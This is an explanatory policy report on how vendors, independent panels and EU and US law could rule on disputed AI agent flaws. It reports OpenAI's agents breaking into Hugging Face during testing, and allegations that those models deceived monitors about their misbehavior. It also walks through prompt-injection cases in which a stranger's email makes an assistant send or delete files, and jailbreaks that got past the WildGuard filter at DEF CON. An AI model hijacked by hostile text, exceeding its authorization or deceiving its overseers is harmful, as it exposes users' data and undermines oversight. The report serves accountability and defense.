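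For the inbox flaw, a researcher could use FLARE-AI to send the same report to the assistant's vendor, CERT/CC and an incident database at the same time, and each would apply its own rules. If the vendor closed the report as intended behavior, the researcher could not appeal through FLARE-AI, which routes reports but does not rule on them. The vendor might still find it harder to keep its refusal quiet, because the other organizations would have the report too. Security researchers tried early versions of the tool on real flaws they had found, but Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes.

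### The trial at DEF CON

Cattell and colleagues planned to test their process at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas, in August 2024. According to *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024), over two days 495 participants looked for flaws in OLMo, an open language model from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, and submitted 200 reports. The organizers paid out $7,400 of a $10,000 prize fund.

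Judges assessed whether each report was important, whether the evidence supported it, and whether the behavior contradicted OLMo's model card. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* explains that, because a model's answers vary randomly, participants had to prove that their inputs were statistically likely to produce bad outputs.

The plan included independent experts to mediate between participants and the vendor, but the judges came from the Allen Institute and its safety partner, UL Research Institutes. AI Village's *Strategies for GRT2 Participants* describes them as "first line adjudicators" playing the role of a company. Volunteers took the participants' side and helped them improve their reports. The trial therefore showed how a vendor might judge reports when participants have advocates, and provides little evidence about an independent panel.

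Two participants' reports show what the judges accepted. A security engineer first submitted individual prompts that got past WildGuard, the filter meant to block harmful requests and answers. The judges rejected these as isolated failures. The engineer later showed that whole categories of prompts worked and won two $500 awards, a $1,000 bonus and some smaller payments, totaling $2,350. A policy researcher noticed that the card seemed to support every common use of a language model, and showed OLMo giving legal advice that was sometimes wrong or invented. The judges accepted this report and changed the card to say that OLMo was not for legal advice.

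The second result is a reason to doubt that a panel would force vendors to fix agents, because the judges agreed with the researcher and the remedy was still a disclaimer. That may be reasonable for a free research model, but many of the researchers in agent disputes already had a disclaimer and wanted a safer product.

Several things went wrong:

- **The rules changed during the event.** After half a day, the judges raised the main award tenfold to $500 and added a $50 award for single prompts, according to AI Village's *Day 1 GRT2 Judging Recap and Notes*. Participants then mass-produced jailbreaks for $50 each, so at the end of the first day the judges stopped paying the lower award for them.
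- **The product was set up wrongly.** When WildGuard detected a harmful request, it was supposed to guarantee a refusal. Instead, the organizers' setup asked OLMo again with an added instruction to refuse, which made jailbreaks easier. The judges discovered this only while processing reports.
- **Judging took a lot of work.** McGregor and colleagues compare each report to a small scientific paper that needs peer review. The judges sent most reports back at the first stage.
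- **Some reports needed specialists.** Legal experts happened to be available, but the judges expect that a product with a wider public would receive more varied reports.

One part worked very well. The organizers' software recorded every prompt and answer, so nobody could mislead the judges by submitting only the failures.

The trial was easier to judge than a real agent dispute. OLMo had no access to anyone's email or files, so judges never had to decide whether a user had authorized an action. The organizers had also filled the card with "intentionally lofty and unachievable claims" to give participants something to contradict. A company would promise much less if it expected a panel to hold it to its card.

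### Registries, invited investigators and accident boards

Other kinds of outside judgment already exist, and the least intrusive is an incident registry, which collects reports of AI failures. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that includes the calendar attack on Claude Desktop. The entry, *Zero-Click RCE Vulnerability in Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes 10,000+ Users*, classifies the attack as an "AI Incident" on the grounds that it "directly led to harm". The entry names no victim, and LayerX had demonstrated the attack in a test, so "hazard" would have been more accurate. An AI system wrote the explanation, and a notice warns readers not to treat the entry as the OECD's official view. A registry can help people find disputes and see how often similar ones occur, but an entry like this doesn't settle them.

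Investigators can learn far more when a company invites them in. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI then let two people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spend six days on its premises studying the agents' behavior. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the investigators saw about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning and spoke in depth with nine researchers. When they pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back and gave them more data.

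OpenAI also limited the investigation to dates it chose. The two sides agreed on seven questions, none of which covered how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. The investigators couldn't run the main model involved. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published account except the general scope and terms of the investigation. METR took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for its analysis.

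METR acknowledged worrying that a critical report might discourage companies from inviting investigators again, and said this affected some decisions during drafting and editing. It stands by its conclusions. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* criticized OpenAI's "extremely restrictive terms" rather than METR, and wanted access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

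The National Transportation Safety Board's (NTSB) *Annual Report to Congress 2025* describes an independent agency that Congress has charged with investigating every civil aviation accident in the United States, so it doesn't need an invitation. The board determines the probable cause and recommends changes, but it can't order them. After a passenger jet and an Army helicopter collided over Washington in January 2025, the board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, testified that equipment showing pilots the position of nearby aircraft would have prevented the accident. The Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Chair Testifies Before Senate Commerce Committee on DCA Crash Investigation* notes that the board had urged regulators to require this equipment after a 2019 collision in Alaska. Regulators still had not required it when Homendy testified.

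An independent panel would need a rule for deciding what counts as a failure. Accident boards mostly do without one because they start from a crash that everyone agrees was bad. Most disputes over agent flaws start from a researcher's demonstration, before anyone has suffered harm, and the parties disagree about whether anything went wrong.

### How a panel could work

Nobody has yet run an independent panel of the kind Cattell and colleagues describe, so the details are not settled. They suggest that the expert panels others have proposed for AI audits could also hear these appeals. This would save money, but it doesn't settle who would appoint and pay the experts.

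If a vendor paid for each case, it could take its business to a more sympathetic panel. An annual fee based on each vendor's revenue would be safer. Vendors, researchers and large customers could each nominate a third of the pool of panelists, with three drawn by lot for each case. The vendor's competitors and companies that sell protection against the flaw should not judge the case. METR's experience suggests that no panelist's future work should depend on an invitation from the vendor.

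Researchers should be able to appeal once a vendor has given its final answer. There is a good case for letting customers appeal too, because they bear much of the loss if the vendor is wrong and may learn about a flaw only after a researcher gives up. The panel should leave reward sizes to the bounty programs, but it should hear disputes over "duplicate" labels when the researcher can't see the earlier report.

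Both sides would have to provide evidence. The researcher should submit the product version, the settings and a record of every attempt, including failures. The vendor should submit its threat model as it stood on the day of the report and show what the user saw before giving permission. In Mindgard's case, the dated threat model would have settled whether Google's later changes to its known-issues page mattered. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) proposes that developers keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the tools an agent used, so that investigators can reconstruct what happened. A panel would need the same material. The panel should also test the product, since even OLMo's developers didn't know at first how its filter was set up.

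The hardest choice is whose policy the panel applies. If it uses only the vendor's threat model, it can catch a vendor that breaks its own rules but can't correct a bad threat model. Relying only on users' expectations would make its rulings hard to predict. A sensible compromise would be to start with the vendor's written promises and set aside an exclusion only if it was never made clear to users in the product or if it rules out a common use.

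A ruling could require the vendor to record the flaw as a vulnerability and warn its customers, while letting the vendor decide whether and how to change the product. This is a large concession, but a panel with the power to order redesigns would need to understand every product as well as its engineers do, and few vendors would agree to join. Warnings are also what customers have most often lacked when vendors fixed flaws silently.

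The number of cases would be a serious but manageable problem. If three panelists each spent two days on a case, a full-time pool of 15 people working 220 days a year could decide 550 cases. The NTSB has more than 1,000 domestic investigations under way, but it has a permanent staff and public money. A panel could limit appeals by requiring a working demonstration and a small deposit, refundable unless the appeal is frivolous. If it also published its reasons, one ruling on whether trusting a folder means agreeing to start its MCP servers would guide the makers of all four coding tools that Adversa AI tested.

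### An invented appeal

Suppose a researcher reports variant (c) of the inbox example, in which the user turned confirmations off last month. The stranger's email gets the assistant to forward the contract in 18 of 60 runs. The vendor closes the report because its threat model excludes anything the assistant does with confirmations off, and the researcher appeals.

In the first week, a panel staff member checks that the demonstration works and that the vendor's refusal is final. The vendor then submits its threat model, the text of the setting and, in confidence, the number of customers who use it. The setting is called "Act without asking me", and its description doesn't mention text from outsiders. About 40% of business customers have turned it on. The panel installs the same version and reproduces the theft in five of 20 runs.

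The ruling depends on which policy the panel applies:

| Policy | Likely ruling | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor's threat model | Intended behavior | It excludes actions taken with confirmations off |
| What the product told the user | Vulnerability | The user agreed to skip questions, and the setting did not mention strangers' requests |
| Common use | Vulnerability | Too many customers use the setting for the vendor to exclude it |

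Under the compromise described above, two of the three members rule on day 30 that this is a vulnerability. The third dissents, arguing that the setting worked exactly as its name implied and that anyone who turns off confirmations should expect some unwanted actions. The vendor must warn customers within 14 days. It may keep the setting, and it chooses to have the assistant ask for confirmation only before sending a file to someone the user has never written to. This will annoy some users who often write to new people, but far less than bringing back every prompt would.

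If the setting's description had warned that emails could make the assistant send files to strangers, the second row would change to "intended behavior" but the third would not. A panel that looked only at warnings would encourage vendors to write more of them. The common-use test gives a warning less weight when customers need the feature to do their work.

### What vendors could object

Vendors can fairly say that outsiders don't understand their products. A panel might call a behavior a flaw without knowing that the obvious fix would break something else, or that another safeguard already limits the damage. The DEF CON judges needed inside knowledge to discover that WildGuard was misconfigured. But most disputes over agents are about what a user agreed to and what an attacker gained, and neither question requires much knowledge of the code. The vendor can explain the rest to the panel.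 If the panel leaves the repair to the vendor, a misunderstanding would at worst lead to an unnecessary warning, not a broken product. Unnecessary warnings do take up security teams' time.

Panels are also slow, and agents change every few weeks. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports METR's view that a full investigation of an agent's misbehavior could take weeks or months. METR wants investigators to be able to run the models, interview staff and search the training data. A panel would need much less, because it wouldn't have to explain why a model misbehaved. Thirty days is realistic for a narrow question, and is far less than the two and a half years or more that Microsoft took to change its answer on DogWalk. Even if the vendor has replaced the tested version by then, the ruling will still apply to the same design in the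 new version. If attackers are already using the flaw, the panel should be able to ask for an early warning to customers.

The third objection is that a panel would be an attractive target, because it would hold working attacks on products that the vendor has not fixed and may never fix. Longpre and colleagues recognize this danger in any central collection of flaws, and FLARE-AI avoids it by not storing reports centrally. A panel can't avoid it entirely, but it can restrict each file to the people working on the case, delete the attack text afterward and publish only a description of the behavior. The researcher could agree to stay silent until the ruling, which would give the vendor more protection than it now has after closing a report. The vendor could ask the panel to withhold details from the published ruling, but the panel should decide. If the two disagree about what matters, readers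 should at least learn that something is missing, as METR arranged with OpenAI.

Vendors may refuse to take part. They already have the final say and have little reason to give it up, unless large customers make membership a condition of buying their agents or several competitors join first. Vendors with good records would gain the most, since a panel's rulings would let buyers compare them with careless ones. A vendor that joined voluntarily could also leave after losing an important case, so the membership contract should require it to honor rulings on every report it received before leaving.

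## Can the law overrule the vendor's label?

A law can bind every vendor that sells in a country, while an independent panel could hear cases only against vendors that agreed to join. Two European Union laws provide ways to judge a product regardless of what its maker intended. Neither fully applies yet, and each excludes some agents or some kinds of harm. The United States has no general law that requires a vendor to accept a researcher's report, so cases there depend largely on what the vendor promised.

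### "Intended behavior" under the Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security rules for hardware and software sold in the EU. It defines a vulnerability as "a weakness, susceptibility or flaw" in a product that a cyber threat can exploit. Unlike the CERT/CC and CVE definitions, it doesn't mention a policy, and it doesn't mention intention either. Microsoft's old argument that AutoRun wasn't a vulnerability because it was "by design" would fail under this wording.

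The law's term "susceptibility" describes prompt injection well, but it may be too broad. From December 2027, manufacturers may not sell products with "known exploitable vulnerabilities", meaning those an adversary could effectively use in practice. If David C is right that developers can never make a language model immune to hostile text, a literal reading would ban the sale of every agent that reads strangers' emails.

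The Act probably doesn't go that far. The ban applies "where applicable", based on the manufacturer's risk assessment. The European Commission's guidance on the Act, adopted on July 27, 2026, allows some remaining risk, according to *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick. If a manufacturer can't reduce the risk enough, it may have to change the product's design, functions or intended purpose. An authority could therefore tolerate a model that hostile text sometimes hijacks, but object to a product that lets the hijacked model email any file to anyone.

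The Act's risk assessment starts from the product's "intended purpose", so a vendor might try to reintroduce its intentions there by writing that its assistant is only for mail from trusted colleagues. But the Act takes the intended purpose from advertising as well as instructions. Anthropic warned Cowork users about sensitive files while encouraging them to organize their desktops with it, and that encouragement would have counted too. The manufacturer must also consider "reasonably foreseeable use", which covers what people are likely to do with a product whether or not the manufacturer listed it. This resembles the common-use clause that Cattell and colleagues proposed for a panel.

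The guidance also limits how much risk a vendor can accept on its customers' behalf. According to Schutzwerk's *The new CRA guidance in practice*, cost, commercial strategy and internal risk tolerance do not by themselves show that a manufacturer has dealt with a risk. The guidance is not binding, but Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes that authorities are expected to refer to it.

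Vendors still have one good argument, that the user consented. The Act requires a secure default configuration, so an assistant that asks for confirmation by default meets that requirement even if the user later turns confirmations off, as in variant (c) of the inbox example. Another requirement protects data and commands from manipulation "not authorised by the user", so the two sides would still have to argue about what the user had authorized.

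### What vendors must report, fix and publish

One duty already applies. Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have had to report any actively exploited vulnerability, which means one that a malicious actor has reliably been shown to have used without the system owner's permission. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), a factsheet from the EU's cybersecurity agency, sets out the deadlines:

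- **Within 24 hours** of becoming aware, the manufacturer sends an early warning.
- **Within 72 hours**, it sends general information and a first assessment.
- **Within 14 days of a fix or other corrective measure becoming available**, it sends a final report.

The reports go to ENISA and to a national incident response team. The manufacturer must also inform affected users, and if it is slow to do so, the response team may tell them instead.

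A researcher's demonstration does not trigger this duty, because the researcher is not a malicious actor. Most of the disputed agent flaws would therefore not have triggered it. Follina would have, because the researchers who reported it told Microsoft that attackers were already using it.

A vendor that believes the behavior is intended may conclude that it has nothing to report. If an authority disagrees, the vendor can face a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. But the article on fines, like most of the Act, does not apply until December 11, 2027, so the Act's own fines cannot enforce the reporting duty for its first 15 months.

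The European Union will add much broader duties on that date. Manufacturers will have to fix vulnerabilities without delay, normally for at least five years, and have a policy on coordinated disclosure. That should give researchers a reporting channel at many vendors that now have none. Once a fix is available, the manufacturer must publish a description of the vulnerability, its severity and what users should do. It can postpone publication until users have had a chance to install the fix, but it can't stay silent indefinitely the way vendors did after several of the agent repairs. However, the Act does not require a CVE, and a vendor could still describe a repair as a general improvement.

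From the same date, researchers will have a formal right to report a vulnerability to a national response team or ENISA, but neither has to decide whether the vendor's label was correct. Only a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces product rules, could decide that, and only if it took up the case.

Such an authority can demand internal documents and evaluate a product that seems to present a significant cybersecurity risk. If the product breaks the rules, the authority must order the company to correct, withdraw or recall it. It can order changes even to a product that complies with the Act if the product also endangers, for example, people's health or fundamental rights. Neither the CVE Program nor the panel described earlier could force a vendor to change an agent.

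Products on the market before December 11, 2027, are exempt from all of the Act's requirements except the reporting duty, unless their makers substantially modify them. Under the Act, adding a new kind of input may count as such a modification. Agents gain features so often that few are likely to stay exempt for long.

These dates and definitions have not changed since 2024. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2025) corrected "obvious errors", and according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026), the July guidance "changes no obligation and no date".

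### Which agents the Act leaves out

The Act covers software that a manufacturer supplies for users to run themselves. Orrick reports that the Act usually doesn't cover software that runs remotely. It therefore probably covers Claude Desktop and Antigravity, which people install, but probably not a chatbot that people use only through a website. The Act might not cover the Reprompt attack on Copilot's website or the false alerts in ChatGPT's summaries for the same reason. A separate directive gives larger cloud companies security duties, but it doesn't directly set requirements for products.

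An installed agent usually relies on a model running on the vendor's servers. The Act also covers that remote processing if the agent couldn't perform one of its functions without it and the vendor is responsible for the software. If the vendor rents the model from another company, the Act may not cover that company's service.

The Act covers open-source software only if someone supplies it commercially. A free agent with volunteer maintainers, who accept donations without seeking a profit, is normally exempt. A company that gives an agent away to make money from another service may not be exempt. Organizations that support open-source projects meant for commercial use have lighter duties as "stewards". They must have a security policy, cooperate with authorities and report some exploited vulnerabilities, but they can't be fined under the Act.

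In the dispute over MCP, these rules mostly support Anthropic's view of who must protect users. A company that sells a product containing an open-source kit must check the kit, handle its vulnerabilities within the product and report them to the kit's maintainers. The foundation that hosts MCP might be a steward, but the Act would not make it responsible for every application.

### What people are entitled to expect

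The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 on liability for defective products* (2024) lets injured people claim compensation from a manufacturer without proving that the manufacturer was careless. According to the European Parliament's summary, the directive covers software and applies to products that reach the market or enter service after December 9, 2026. Member states have to write it into national law.

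A product is defective if it does not provide "the safety that a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. Courts consider the product's presentation and instructions, its foreseeable use, the other products it will work with, and relevant cybersecurity requirements. They do not ask whether the maker intended the behavior. A warning can still help the maker, because it affects what people may reasonably expect.

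The directive also closes part of the gap for online agents. According to Pliauskaite (2024), in *EU Product Liability Directive Reform*, the directive covers software as a service and AI systems. It excludes free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity.

Its main weakness here is that it covers only some kinds of harm. Individuals can claim for injury, property damage, and the destruction or corruption of data that they don't use for professional purposes. Purely financial losses and privacy violations don't count by themselves. Most of the disputed attacks steal data without destroying it, so their victims would need another basis for a claim, such as data protection law.

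### One flaw under both laws

Suppose a company releases a desktop version of the inbox assistant in the EU in February 2028. A researcher shows that, when confirmations are off, a stranger's email can make it send and delete files. The company closes the report as intended behavior. In May, an attacker uses this method against a home user. The assistant forwards a confidential work contract and deletes the family's photographs, and recovering the photographs costs €2,000.

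Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the case could go like this:

1. **Scope.** The customer installed the assistant, so the Act applies to it and to the company's servers that run its model.
2. **Vulnerability.** A hostile email can exploit the assistant. The company's intention is irrelevant to the definition.
3. **Compliance.** The company points out that confirmations were on by default. The authority replies that people foreseeably turn them off, and that the company could have limited the damage by making deleted files recoverable.
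4. **Reporting.** Once the company is reasonably certain that an attack has occurred, it has 24 hours to send the first warning. The customer gave the assistant permission to act, but gave the attacker none.
5. **Orders.** If the authority finds a breach, it requires a correction and may impose a fine. The company might choose recoverable deletion, or a confirmation before the assistant deletes many files at once.

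The customer's claim for compensation raises different questions:

1. **Damage.** The photographs count because they are personal data that the attack destroyed. The contract doesn't, both because it was for work and because the attack copied it without destroying it.
2. **Defect.** The court asks what safety the customer could expect. If the setting promised only fewer interruptions, the customer has a strong case. A clear warning that strangers' emails could delete files would weaken it. If the customer proves that the company broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, the court presumes a defect unless the company can rebut it.
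3. **Defenses.** The attacker's involvement does not reduce the company's liability, though the customer's own fault may. The company can't exclude liability in its terms of service. It also can't plausibly claim that nobody could have discovered the danger, since prompt injection was well known by 2028.

The customer would probably recover most or all of the €2,000, but nothing for the contract under this directive. The "intended behavior" label would not decide either case, though the wording of the setting could strongly affect both.

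### What US law offers

US companies generally have no duty to accept a vulnerability report, assign a CVE or fix a flaw, although some sectors, such as medical devices, have their own rules. The main federal tool is the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. In 2020, for example, the Federal Trade Commission settled with Zoom over claims that the company had misled users about the encryption of their meetings. The case was based on what Zoom had promised, so the commission did not need to show that the weaker encryption was a bug.

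A practice can also be unfair without a broken promise if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. A vendor could argue that users can avoid an attack by leaving confirmations on, and users could answer that they can't reasonably avoid a danger nobody explained to them.

California is testing similar ideas in state court, where it sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state alleges unlawful business practices and a public nuisance. It wants court orders, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and $2,500 from each defendant for every proven violation of the Unfair Competition Law. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI acknowledged more than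 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents in testing but publicly disclosed only 27.

California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The state also alleges that OpenAI's models "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior" despite the company's safety assurances (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it has since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

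The case does not involve a researcher's rejected report, and the agents were in a test when they attacked. The court could decide the case without considering what counts as a vulnerability. But if the court rules that inadequate safeguards are themselves an unfair practice or a nuisance, California could challenge a dangerous agent whatever its vendor calls the behavior.

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would go further by making developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. If the final wording depended on intention, a vendor might use the "intended behavior" label as a defense. The EU's definitions avoid this problem. Liability would also depend on whether a customer who loses a file to a hijacked assistant counts as a third party.

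The status of each measure on December 5, 2026, is:

| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act: reporting exploited vulnerabilities | Law, and already applies |
| Cyber Resilience Act: most other duties, orders and fines | Law, but applies from December 11, 2027 |
| EU product liability directive | Law, for products placed on the market after December 9, 2026 |
| US federal ban on unfair or deceptive practices | Law, and already applies |
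| California's suit against OpenAI | Pending, with no ruling on the claims |
| SAFE AI Act | Proposal |

### Would vendors promise more or less?

The main EU duties haven't started, so it isn't yet clear how vendors will respond to them. Two older examples conflict. American banks had to refund customers and had lower fraud, which suggests that liability encourages companies to look for weaknesses. In the DEF CON trial, however, OLMo's judges responded to a valid report by adding an exclusion to the model card.

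How vendors respond probably depends on what the law punishes. If it punishes broken promises, a cautious lawyer may advise a vendor to promise less and exclude more from its threat model. California's complaint could have this effect, because a company can avoid publishing an incident count that is too low by not publishing one.

Under the EU rules, a vendor can't exclude a foreseeable use by leaving it out of a document. Manufacturers will also have to warn users about foreseeable circumstances, including misuse, that may lead to significant cybersecurity risks. A limitation that now appears only in a bounty policy may have to appear in the product's instructions. Vendors could still narrow their obligations by moving an agent entirely online or withholding a feature from European customers.

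The Act also makes it risky to close a report carelessly. Manufacturers must document vulnerabilities they learn of and any relevant information outsiders give them. They must also act if they have reason to believe a product breaks the rules. A report marked "intended behavior" could later be evidence that the vendor knew about the danger.

Fines could change the vendor's decision in the earlier invented example, where it saved $200,000 by rejecting the report about the stolen contract. Even a 2% chance of a $15 million fine would add an expected cost of $300,000 to rejecting the report, making it cheaper to accept. The product liability directive would hardly affect the decision, because it does not cover a stolen business contract.
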